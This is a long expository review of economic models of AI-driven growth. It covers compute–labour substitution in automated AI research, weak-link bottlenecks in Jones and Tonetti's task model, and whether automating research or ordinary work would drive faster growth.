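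The weakest input is research compute. AI companies rarely publish it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, its size wouldn't affect the estimates, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate of 90 percent for experiments at OpenAI in the same year would make research compute nine times training compute rather than one-third, though the two figures are probably based on different definitions of training.

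The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the near-frontier version most. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments at each company never changes, and Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the close fit, which accounts for 98 percent of the variation, is partly automatic. In addition, the staff numbers include people outside research, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess much of the pay data and which chips each company used.

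The version that uses raw compute has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The estimates do show that the result depends heavily on whether progress requires experiments near the size of the largest models.

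### Have past advances needed large experiments?

Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted past advances in language models into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of computing power. They tested several on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three that work at every scale, including a way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, together made training 3.5 times as efficient. The transformer, by contrast, brings a gain of 10 to 50 times or more at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances that need a lot of computing power account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

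DeepSeek is a partial exception. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet the final training run of its V3 model took only 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Meta model took 31 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms can make up for a lot of missing hardware, but Josephson notes that the most important ones work best at large scale.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms made training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times as efficient for the largest ones.

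This history supports the sceptics less than the 99 percent figure suggests. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances Josephson found were the transformer and designs derived from it, so the result is close to a single case. An advance that works best at large scale may still be detectable in small experiments. In the tests Ho described, the transformer was already six times as efficient as its predecessor in tiny training runs. A good researcher could have noticed that advantage and seen it grow with scale without running a near-frontier experiment. Josephson's tests also left out the later stages of training, such as learning by trial and error, which often use smaller models but many experiments.

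### AI researchers need chips too

Automated researchers run on the same stock of chips that a company uses for experiments, so if that stock is fixed, each added researcher leaves less computing power for testing ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

In Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability, if AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, total research can never exceed what the human researchers and the existing AI workforce could do together. Greater efficiency has the same effect as increasing the number of AI researchers.

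Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to estimate how fast AI's capability grows. METR times people on various tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

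In 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency is a weaker factor than AI's capabilities. In 37 percent, AI becomes capable quickly enough for an explosion but efficiency improves too slowly, while the reverse happens in only 7 percent. So a shortage of AI workers on a fixed stock of chips is a more likely obstacle than tasks AI can't do, at least if METR's tasks resemble AI research. The calculation counts AI that chooses research directions better than the best people only as a gain in efficiency.

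### Can AI choose better experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill directly. They gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, each with a budget of 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Participants only chose experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill could not affect the scores.

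The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human results with 2.3 times less computing time (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). This ratio has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. In the two-input formula, choosing better experiments works like adding chips. If the same advantage held inside AI companies, it would raise a ceiling of 6 to 13, and a ceiling of 32 would rise to 74.

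That assumption is very uncertain. The problems used one chip and could be scored quickly and reliably, which is often not possible in research on the largest models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, an earlier model's advantage fell by about half, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few problems. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. An AI judge found no truly new component in 540 solutions from the models, but it found none in the human experts' solutions either.

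Jaffe and Sherburn also increased the amount of thinking without raising the computing budget, which comes close to adding labour without adding chips. They had Claude Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran. It also searched the literature more widely, wrote down predictions and decided in advance when to stop an experiment. This cut the computing time needed to reach the same results by a factor of about 1.4, but cost 53 percent more. The 95 percent range for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

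They then apply the recent trend to two existing models of AI progress, and call the results naive extrapolations. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance that better research judgement alone would make AI progress accelerate without limit rises from 51 to 88 percent. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress would sustain its own acceleration across most of the plausible range, provided AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. It would not do so if a third of the money still goes to people and experiments take more than about 30 percent.

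The main comparison can't show how much more labour a researcher needs when compute is scarce, because everyone in it had the same budget. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments to settle this in 2025, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed a direct test among the evidence they wanted. In that test, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. To save money, they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

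The survey would be the cheapest but probably the least useful. To distinguish a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling, a manager would have to tell a gain of 38 percent from one of 41 percent. With a thousand times the labour, research would be 5 times as fast with the ceiling and 32 times as fast without it. No company can hire a thousand times as many people for a test, but it could run a small team's experiments with very different amounts of AI labour.

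## Do tasks still done by people hold back the whole economy?

An AI lab with a million automated researchers may still have to wait for chips. Similarly, a whole economy could be held back if AI did unlimited amounts of some work while electricians and nurses remained scarce. How much this would limit output depends on the task elasticity, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists who expect slow growth usually assume it is well below one.

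### Why computers stayed a small expense

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

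Businesses do not spend a much larger share of their money on computing than they used to. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US private business income spent on computers rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster.

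Suppose people spend half their money on computing and half on nursing, and the task elasticity is 0.5. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper, people buy only 10 times as much of it relative to nursing, so its share of spending drops from 50 percent to 9 percent. Even a huge further improvement in computers then affects only a small part of the economy, and growth depends mostly on nursing. This is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

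But computing's share of spending goes up when computers take over tasks that people used to do, which may be why the share rose in the 1990s. Its later fall fits an elasticity below one but doesn't show how far below.

The idea that such slow tasks are weak links owes much to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. Kremer took inspiration from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold had made a rubber seal, an O-ring, brittle. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers, because someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link, such as the financial system.

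### What is unlimited software worth?

Jones and Tonetti work out how much richer an economy would be if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well. Divide all tasks into two groups, and let s be the share of GDP that now pays for the first. Output compared with today then follows a formula of the same form as the one for compute and labour in AI research, with σ now standing for the task elasticity:

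output = [s × a^ρ + (1 − s) × b^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The letters a and b stand for the amount of work done in each group, again compared with today, so at the start a, b and output all equal 1. As before, if σ is below one and a grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero. If b stays at 1, what remains is (1 − s)^(1/ρ), which is the same as:

output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer. The table shows how much the economy would produce, as a multiple of today's output.

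| Work that machines do infinitely well | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive labour would make the economy only 19 percent richer, which is less than ten years of ordinary growth. If AI doubled the amount of cognitive work, output would rise by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by almost 19 percent. Under these assumptions, how far AI surpasses people at this work has little effect on output.

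The elasticity matters much more. As it rises from 0.3 to 0.75, the gain from cognitive labour rises from 19 percent to 238 percent. At an elasticity of one or more, doing a single task infinitely well would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti consider this a good reason to assume a value below one.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on Conversable Economist, the blog of the journal's managing editor, summarizes Jones's essay. It gives the same 19 percent figure for a larger change, in which AI replaces 50 percent of all inputs to the economy. This result matches the formula at an elasticity of 0.2.

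The formula also holds b at 1, which assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing to the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that they make up half the workforce, and that all of them move to work that machines can't do and are as productive as the people already there. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by 48 percent instead of 19. The true figure is probably lower than 48 percent, because many of them would be less productive in their new jobs, as many accountants would be if they became electricians. But the 19 percent figure assumes that nobody changes jobs or invests the extra income.

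### How much past growth came from automation

To make projections over many decades, economists need to know how fast machines take over tasks and how much faster machines improve than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate both for the past. In their model, a person or a machine does each task, and a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than the person.

At the moment of the switch, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a person would have. A tractor that costs as much as a team of farmhands in its first year does the same work for far less 20 years later. Jones and Tonetti therefore split growth in total factor productivity as follows:

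TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with any other source of productivity, such as better products. The statistics already exclude the effect of more education, so people's remaining improvement is usually small. Without a computer, a graduate today probably isn't much better at writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

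No government agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti relied on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people did in the past and could in principle still do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. For private business as a whole, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. By these estimates, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

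The calculation for private business then goes like this:

1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. As machines took over tasks, people concentrated on fewer of them. At an elasticity of 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points.
3. That leaves at most −0.1 percent a year for the baseline, so people's own improvement and all other sources together added nothing.
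4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for about 1.3 points. Because capital receives only 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent to almost nothing, and further improvements would have added little to growth. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

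The losses are smaller in individual sectors. Farming would have lost 28 percent of its TFP growth after 1950. With a freeze in 1987, the loss would have been 57 percent in car making, 50 percent in both retail and software, and 20 percent in computers. These last four figures are lower than the one for private business mainly because a later freeze leaves less time for losses to build up.

### How solid is the 87 percent?

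The figure is a lower bound only if several assumptions hold. One is that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Another is that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody could have used them for anything new. With fewer buyers, manufacturers would probably have had less reason to improve them.

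The loss depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.1 it is 57 percent, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent, so productivity would have fallen. But the largest doubt is about the automation rate, which ChatGPT estimated. If the true rate were half that estimate, machines would have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

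The estimate of automation's contribution has also changed. The January draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put the share at around half. Automation clearly mattered a lot, but its exact share depends on a language model's estimates of how people worked in 1950.

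### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function, an equation for how research produces new ideas. Research uses a fixed share of everything the economy produces, so when machines take over a task, research becomes cheaper along with all other work. New ideas make machines better at every task and make people slightly better. Firms then automate more tasks, output rises, and more of it goes into research. The returns to research, r, are one-third, close to the estimate for the whole US economy by Bloom and colleagues.

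In the slow simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have since 1950. In the fast one, the gap is 9.5 percentage points, the rate in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. The table gives the results from the March draft.

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
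| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with the old trend | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |
| Income in 2060, compared with the old trend | 13% higher | infinite, unless people must always do some tasks |

Growth speeds up for decades even in the slow simulation, but part of the speed-up comes from an assumption that has little to do with AI. The simulation assumes that other sources of productivity initially lower annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, as they did in the historical estimates, and that this drag slowly fades to nothing. Annual growth rises by only about half a percentage point by 2075, so the fading drag could account for much of the increase.

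The dates in the fast simulation also need correcting. It begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, but US growth has averaged well below that since then. The result makes more sense as a length of time. If all machines began to improve as fast as computers have, it would take about 40 years for the weak links to disappear and growth to explode.

Jones and Tonetti add up the feedback in their model much as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues did for software, chips and the rest of the economy. Growth eventually explodes if the total exceeds one. The total is 2.06 in the fast simulation, well past that threshold, and 0.95 in the slow one, just under it. Growth in the slow simulation would therefore eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

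The fast case has since become faster. In Jones's slides for a Stanford talk in May 2026, its name is "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| Version | Slow case: income above trend in 2060 | Fast case: growth in 2040 | Fast case: income in 2050 compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 19% | none given | none given |
| March draft | 13% | 9.6% | 7.4 times |
| May slides | 15% | 13% | 23.5 times |

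The task elasticity also changed, from 0.5 in the January slides to 0.3 in the March draft. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a value of 0.2 in a newer draft. A lower elasticity should slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs to the fast case. The slow case has stayed much the same, with income 13 to 19 percent above trend by 2060.

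### What the elasticity decides

Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the total feedback in terms of quantities they measured:

total feedback ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The result is about 0.98, close to the exact value of 0.95, when people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, the elasticity is 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent. Only the elasticity and the automation rate vary in the next table.

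| Task elasticity | Automation rate of 1.7%, as in private business | Automation rate of 4%, as in computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, automation at the historical rate would eventually make growth explode. The January draft had this result, but income was only 4 percent above trend by 2040. In the right-hand column, growth explodes at every elasticity shown. So when automation is slow, the elasticity determines whether growth eventually explodes but has little effect on the next few decades. Faster automation changes both the eventual outcome and the next few decades.

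The evidence for 0.3 is indirect, because it comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies whose estimates average 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits for the task elasticity, because they include cases in which a firm gives a machine a task that a person used to do. Davidson's objection to extrapolating far beyond the data in such studies also applies here. Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, chose 0.5, so economists who take weak links seriously have not settled on one value.

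### If machines never learn some tasks

Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run possibilities: machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. They name some tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building.

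If people keep 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5 percent a year, whereas growth explodes if machines take over every task. In the slow simulation, these two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so someone who expects the historical pace to continue doesn't need to know whether machines will eventually do everything to forecast growth over that period.

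Income per person could still grow many times over if people permanently kept a small share of tasks. As machines take over other tasks, more people can work on the ones that remain. Suppose everyone can do that work equally well and the elasticity is 0.3. If the human share falls from today's 19 percent of tasks to 3 percent, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts, income per person would be about 18 times as high as now. If the share falls to 1 percent, income would be about 85 times as high. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would take about 11 years to become 18 times as large.

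Permanent weak links therefore limit how rich an economy can become, but they don't rule out a decade or so of explosive growth before it reaches that limit. Whether that happens depends on how quickly machines reach the last few tasks.

### Can innovation go where the bottlenecks are?

Several replies to Jones and Tonetti are mainly about whether past automation is a good guide to this pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure the past but finds nothing particularly "AI" about it. Coey's main objection is to the model's assumption that every new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task. In a real economy, companies would have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold everything else back.

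The Baumol effect makes this incentive stronger over time. As other work becomes cheap, more and more spending goes to the remaining human tasks, so a machine that could do one of them would be very profitable. But companies have had good reason to automate expensive labour since 1950, and the measured rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes the results. Coey's objection changes the forecast only if AI makes research on bottlenecks more productive than it used to be, or if the rewards grow well beyond what they have been.

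Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas. A better training method for AI counts the same as a better tractor, and all ideas get harder to find at the same rate, so the model doesn't separately represent the loop in which AI improves AI. This matters because published estimates of r for software are often around one, which is three times the value Jones and Tonetti use for all ideas. The fast simulation partly makes up for this by letting all machines improve as quickly as computers did, but it still can't show AI software improving much faster than hardware or the rest of the economy.

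The numbers in the idea production function may not stay fixed either. Coey expects AI to help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. AI may also help them choose better research directions, so extra effort is less often wasted. Coey admits that the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

Two further suggestions concern the tasks themselves. Coey would add digital workers, whose stock grows through investment in AI, as a third way to do each task, alongside machines and people. In the formulas, though, a digital worker is just another machine, so this would speed up growth only if digital workers could do tasks that other machines can't. The other suggestion, which seems more important, is to account for the fact that people often use AI to do their own work better. In the model, a machine either does a task entirely or doesn't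 help with it. If AI made nurses and electricians even 3 percent more productive each year, the weak links would improve six times as fast as Jones and Tonetti assume.

Coey offers no new forecast, and concedes that suggesting changes to a model is far easier than building a better one.

### How fast would automation have to be?

In the extension of their model that includes bottlenecks, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The weak-link model gives an idea of how quickly that is. Once machines do their own tasks in almost unlimited amounts, output can grow only as fast as the remaining human work allows:

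growth of output = population growth + improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)

Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year and people become 0.5 percent more productive each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, the economy can grow by 30 percent a year only if machines take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year. If the elasticity is 0.5, they must take over about 12 percent. The historical rate is 1.7 percent a year in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry. For growth to keep accelerating, the automation rate must also keep rising.

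By this measure, explosive growth would require automation to proceed roughly seven to ten times as fast as it has since 1950. No sector that Jones and Tonetti studied has sustained a pace close to that, but none of them had AI that could learn many kinds of work at once.

*GATE* (2025) introduces Epoch AI's model, which connects investment in computing power, better algorithms and automation to economic growth. Baumol effects are weak in the model, meaning that tasks still done by people hold back output only a little, and this helps explain how growth can reach 30 percent a year by 2035. Epoch put the model online so that people can change its inputs. For anyone who doubts the 30 percent, the first assumptions to check are how quickly AI takes over tasks and how much the remaining tasks slow output.

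Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters once machines can do all the work that growth requires. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks Jones's slow case implies a date in the 2040s or later. According to the post, this difference in timing accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, and Jones's own model should give explosive growth with the earlier date.

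The post also argues that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity rather than the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's formula doesn't support this. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the total feedback by a third, while raising the automation rate to that of the computer industry doubles it.

The case for robots by 2030 is that AI has quickly learned to do longer and longer tasks on a computer, and recent robot software shows signs of making up for clumsy hands. Bayesian Investor infers that AI will progress similarly at physical work. This is possible, but the best data on AI's progress come from software tasks. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than 20 years after driverless vehicles raced in the desert in 2005.

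Some human tasks might also not be weak links. Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks that will stay human for decades includes professional sport, but an economy could build chip factories and power plants very quickly without it. In the model, though, every task on their list is essential. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links that remain after 2030 to be things like energy, whose supply more human labour could do little to increase.

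## Does growth come from automating research or from automating other work?

Robots that wire buildings and help in hospitals would remove weak links even if AI never did any research. Some people who expect explosive growth think such ordinary automation will cause most of it. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize aims to automate all work, find an intelligence explosion implausible. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they still expect the economy to double every year or two at some point, a growth rate of 41 to 100 percent a year.

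### The case for ordinary jobs

In Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that AI used only for research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same AI would add more if businesses used it for all other work.

They begin with how much R&D contributed to American growth in the past:

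1. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. TFP growth was about 0.8 percent a year.
2. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 points a year.
3. Publicly funded R&D is only about a quarter of the total, but its benefits spread more widely. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points.
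4. Together that makes 0.4 points, which is half of TFP growth but only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity.

About half of productivity growth came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and buildings to work with. Much of the rest came from better management, experience on the job and firms learning from one another. The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and by this accounting capital also contributed about five times as much to growth as R&D did.

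Erdil and Barnett then compare the gains from using AI for research with the gains from using it for other work. One percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which is probably five times the effect of 1 percent more R&D. Companies also keep only part of the value of what they discover, so they have less reason to use AI for research. If AI did ordinary jobs instead, the economy would grow, and it could then invest in still more machines and learn from using them. Erdil and Barnett think growth could then be ten times as fast as today or faster.

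### What the accounting leaves out

The one-fifth figure includes only the direct effect of R&D. New technology also gives firms a reason to invest, so part of the capital deepening is due to research too. With labour's share of income at 60 percent, counting that part would raise research's contribution from 0.4 to about 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or 35 percent of the total.

Spillovers could raise R&D's share further. When a firm copies a rival's method or learns to run a new machine, the gain is counted as diffusion or experience, but somebody had to invent the method or machine first. Epoch AI answers this objection with an extreme case. Even if all TFP growth came from R&D, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1 percent more R&D would raise output by only about 0.3 percent, half as much as 1 percent more labour.

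That answer compares percentages, though, and 1 percent of all labour is many more workers than 1 percent of research labour. The US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. A dollar spent on research labour therefore adds about 4 times as much to output as a dollar spent on labour in general by Erdil and Barnett's own estimate, and 10 times as much in the extreme case. The advantage is smaller in practice because R&D also needs equipment and its benefits take years to arrive. Still, while computing power limits the number of AI workers, society may gain most by putting the first of them into research. Once there are enough AI workers to do everyone's job, the much larger amount of ordinary work matters more, which supports Erdil and Barnett's answer.

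### Which jobs would AI take over first?

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large part of ordinary work before it can do all of research. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks on a US government list for medical scientists need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Those 6 include writing journal articles, but not preparing tissue samples or operating electron microscopes. They got similar results when they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. An AI that could do everything on such lists could already do most other jobs.

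Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, however, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. AI researchers also earn very high salaries, so even an expensive AI worker could pay for itself. Their employers know the job well and have detailed records of how people do it. Mistakes matter less than in surgery, since one good idea can make up for many failed experiments. Trammell and Korinek cite a study of 11 occupational groups, which found that language models could affect scientists and researchers the most.

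If AI research is automated first, the historical accounting is of little use for predicting what follows, because past research never produced its own researchers, as automated AI research would. Erdil and Barnett reply that scarce computing power would soon stop this feedback loop. Their reply is weaker for automated chip research, where estimated returns are much higher and progress directly increases the supply of computing power.

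Ordinary automation may not spread smoothly either. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Alex Imas and co-authors expect wages and prices to change gradually while AI gets better at individual tasks. If AI agents also become good enough at coordinating work within firms, employment and wages could change abruptly.

### Machines that build machines

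Trammell and Korinek compare the two kinds of automation in one framework. They find that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

Suppose machines can do all the work of producing goods and services, but people still do the research. Machines can then build more machines, and, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, growth can be fast even if technology doesn't improve. This growth doesn't depend on how hard it is to find new ideas.

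Scarce land slows the loop but need not stop it. Trammell and Korinek use the formula:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − share of income paid to inputs that can accumulate)

Today capital receives about a third of income, so technical progress of 1 percent a year gives growth of about 1.5 percent, leaving population growth aside. If machines replaced all labour and natural resources kept 5 percent of income, the same progress would give growth of 20 percent. That is roughly the threshold for explosive growth, though growth would settle at that rate rather than keep accelerating.

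This can eventually happen even if robots never become cheaper. If wages rise by 2 percent a year, a robot that costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces will break even in about 116 years. The result is a robust prediction of where full automation leads, but not of when.

Now suppose machines do all the research but people remain essential in production. Extra machines then add little to output by themselves, so output grows only as fast as technology and the workforce allow. Each time technology doubles, output doubles and can buy twice as many research machines. But if r is one-third, as Bloom and colleagues' estimates suggest, and researchers never duplicate one another's work, the same percentage improvement in technology now takes eight times as much research. Technology therefore improves at only a quarter of its earlier rate, and without population growth, progress slows toward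 zero. With population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technical progress from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

AI could do better than that. As more people have gone into research, their average ability has probably fallen, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that removes this effect and puts r at three-fifths. Long-run progress would then rise from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year, a large improvement but not an explosion. An explosion requires r to exceed one, as it appears to for chips and may for software.

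Even with a low r, automated research could bring a burst of rapid progress. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. The burst might last long enough to produce machines that can do all the work in production, after which growth would no longer depend on r. Most of the growth could then come from automating other work, as Erdil and Barnett argue, even though automated research, contrary to their view, had started it.

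Automating research may also depend on using AI in other work. Trammell and Korinek note that AI may need much more data on what people learn on the job. If so, virtual researchers would be delayed until AI was in use across the economy.

Companies might also respond to cheaper research by pursuing smaller improvements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that can combine similar ideas for small, safe improvements or distant ones for risky breakthroughs. Some automation can make breakthroughs more attractive, but beyond a certain point, rivals may replace each invention so quickly that firms go back to small improvements. Total progress can still speed up, because the improvements come more often. The paper also cites a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many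 papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent.

### Research as a chain of tasks

So far, "automating research" has meant automating all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks what happens when AI automates only part of it. He treats research as a set of complementary tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and running an experiment. In his model, a lab divides a fixed budget among these tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

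In his main example the elasticity between research tasks is 0.5. If AI does some of the tasks infinitely well, the formula is then simple:

speed-up = 1 / (share of the original budget that paid for the remaining tasks)²

The remaining tasks' share of the budget affects progress in two ways. If those tasks took half the budget before automation, progress doubles because the automated tasks no longer slow it down, and doubles again because the lab can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks.

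About two-thirds of R&D spending goes to labour and one-third to equipment, buildings and materials. The table shows the formula's results for different degrees of automation.

| Work done infinitely well | Budget share of remaining work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All non-labour tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
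| All non-labour tasks and half of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

However good AI is at each task, it must take over slightly more than half of human researchers' work to make research ten times as fast. Beyond that point, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does each one. If people keep 40 percent of their tasks, AI has to become about 100 times as productive to reach a tenfold speed-up. If they keep 20 percent, it has to become only about 10 times as productive.

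The last three rows are generous because they assume that microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending became no more productive, automating 90 percent of human tasks would make research about 18 times as fast instead of 225 times.

The elasticity of 0.5 has some support from Benjamin Jones and a co-author, who estimated it for hundreds of fields of science and technology and found a median close to that value. But they compared teams of people with different abilities, which may be a poor guide to replacing people with machines. At an elasticity of 0.67, the speed-up in the last row would be more than 3,000 times.

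An economy also combines the results of many fields, so slow fields limit growth a second time, as weak links in production. Benjamin Jones calls this the double bottleneck. A 225-fold speed-up in software research would add much less to growth if research in medicine, construction and energy stayed slow.

He adds that small gains matter a great deal over long periods. If a 1.44-fold speed-up permanently raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be almost 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

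### How the gains differ between fields

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to particular sciences. They classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, surveyed 528 researchers, and used an economic model to calculate how much AI could raise research output.

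| | If researchers made full use of current AI | If AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and statistics | about 2 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry and biology | | 3 to 4 times |

In the right-hand column, the difference comes from the physical work that remains. For comparison, Benjamin Jones's formula gives a 16-fold speed-up when the remaining tasks took a quarter of the budget and a 4-fold speed-up when they took half.

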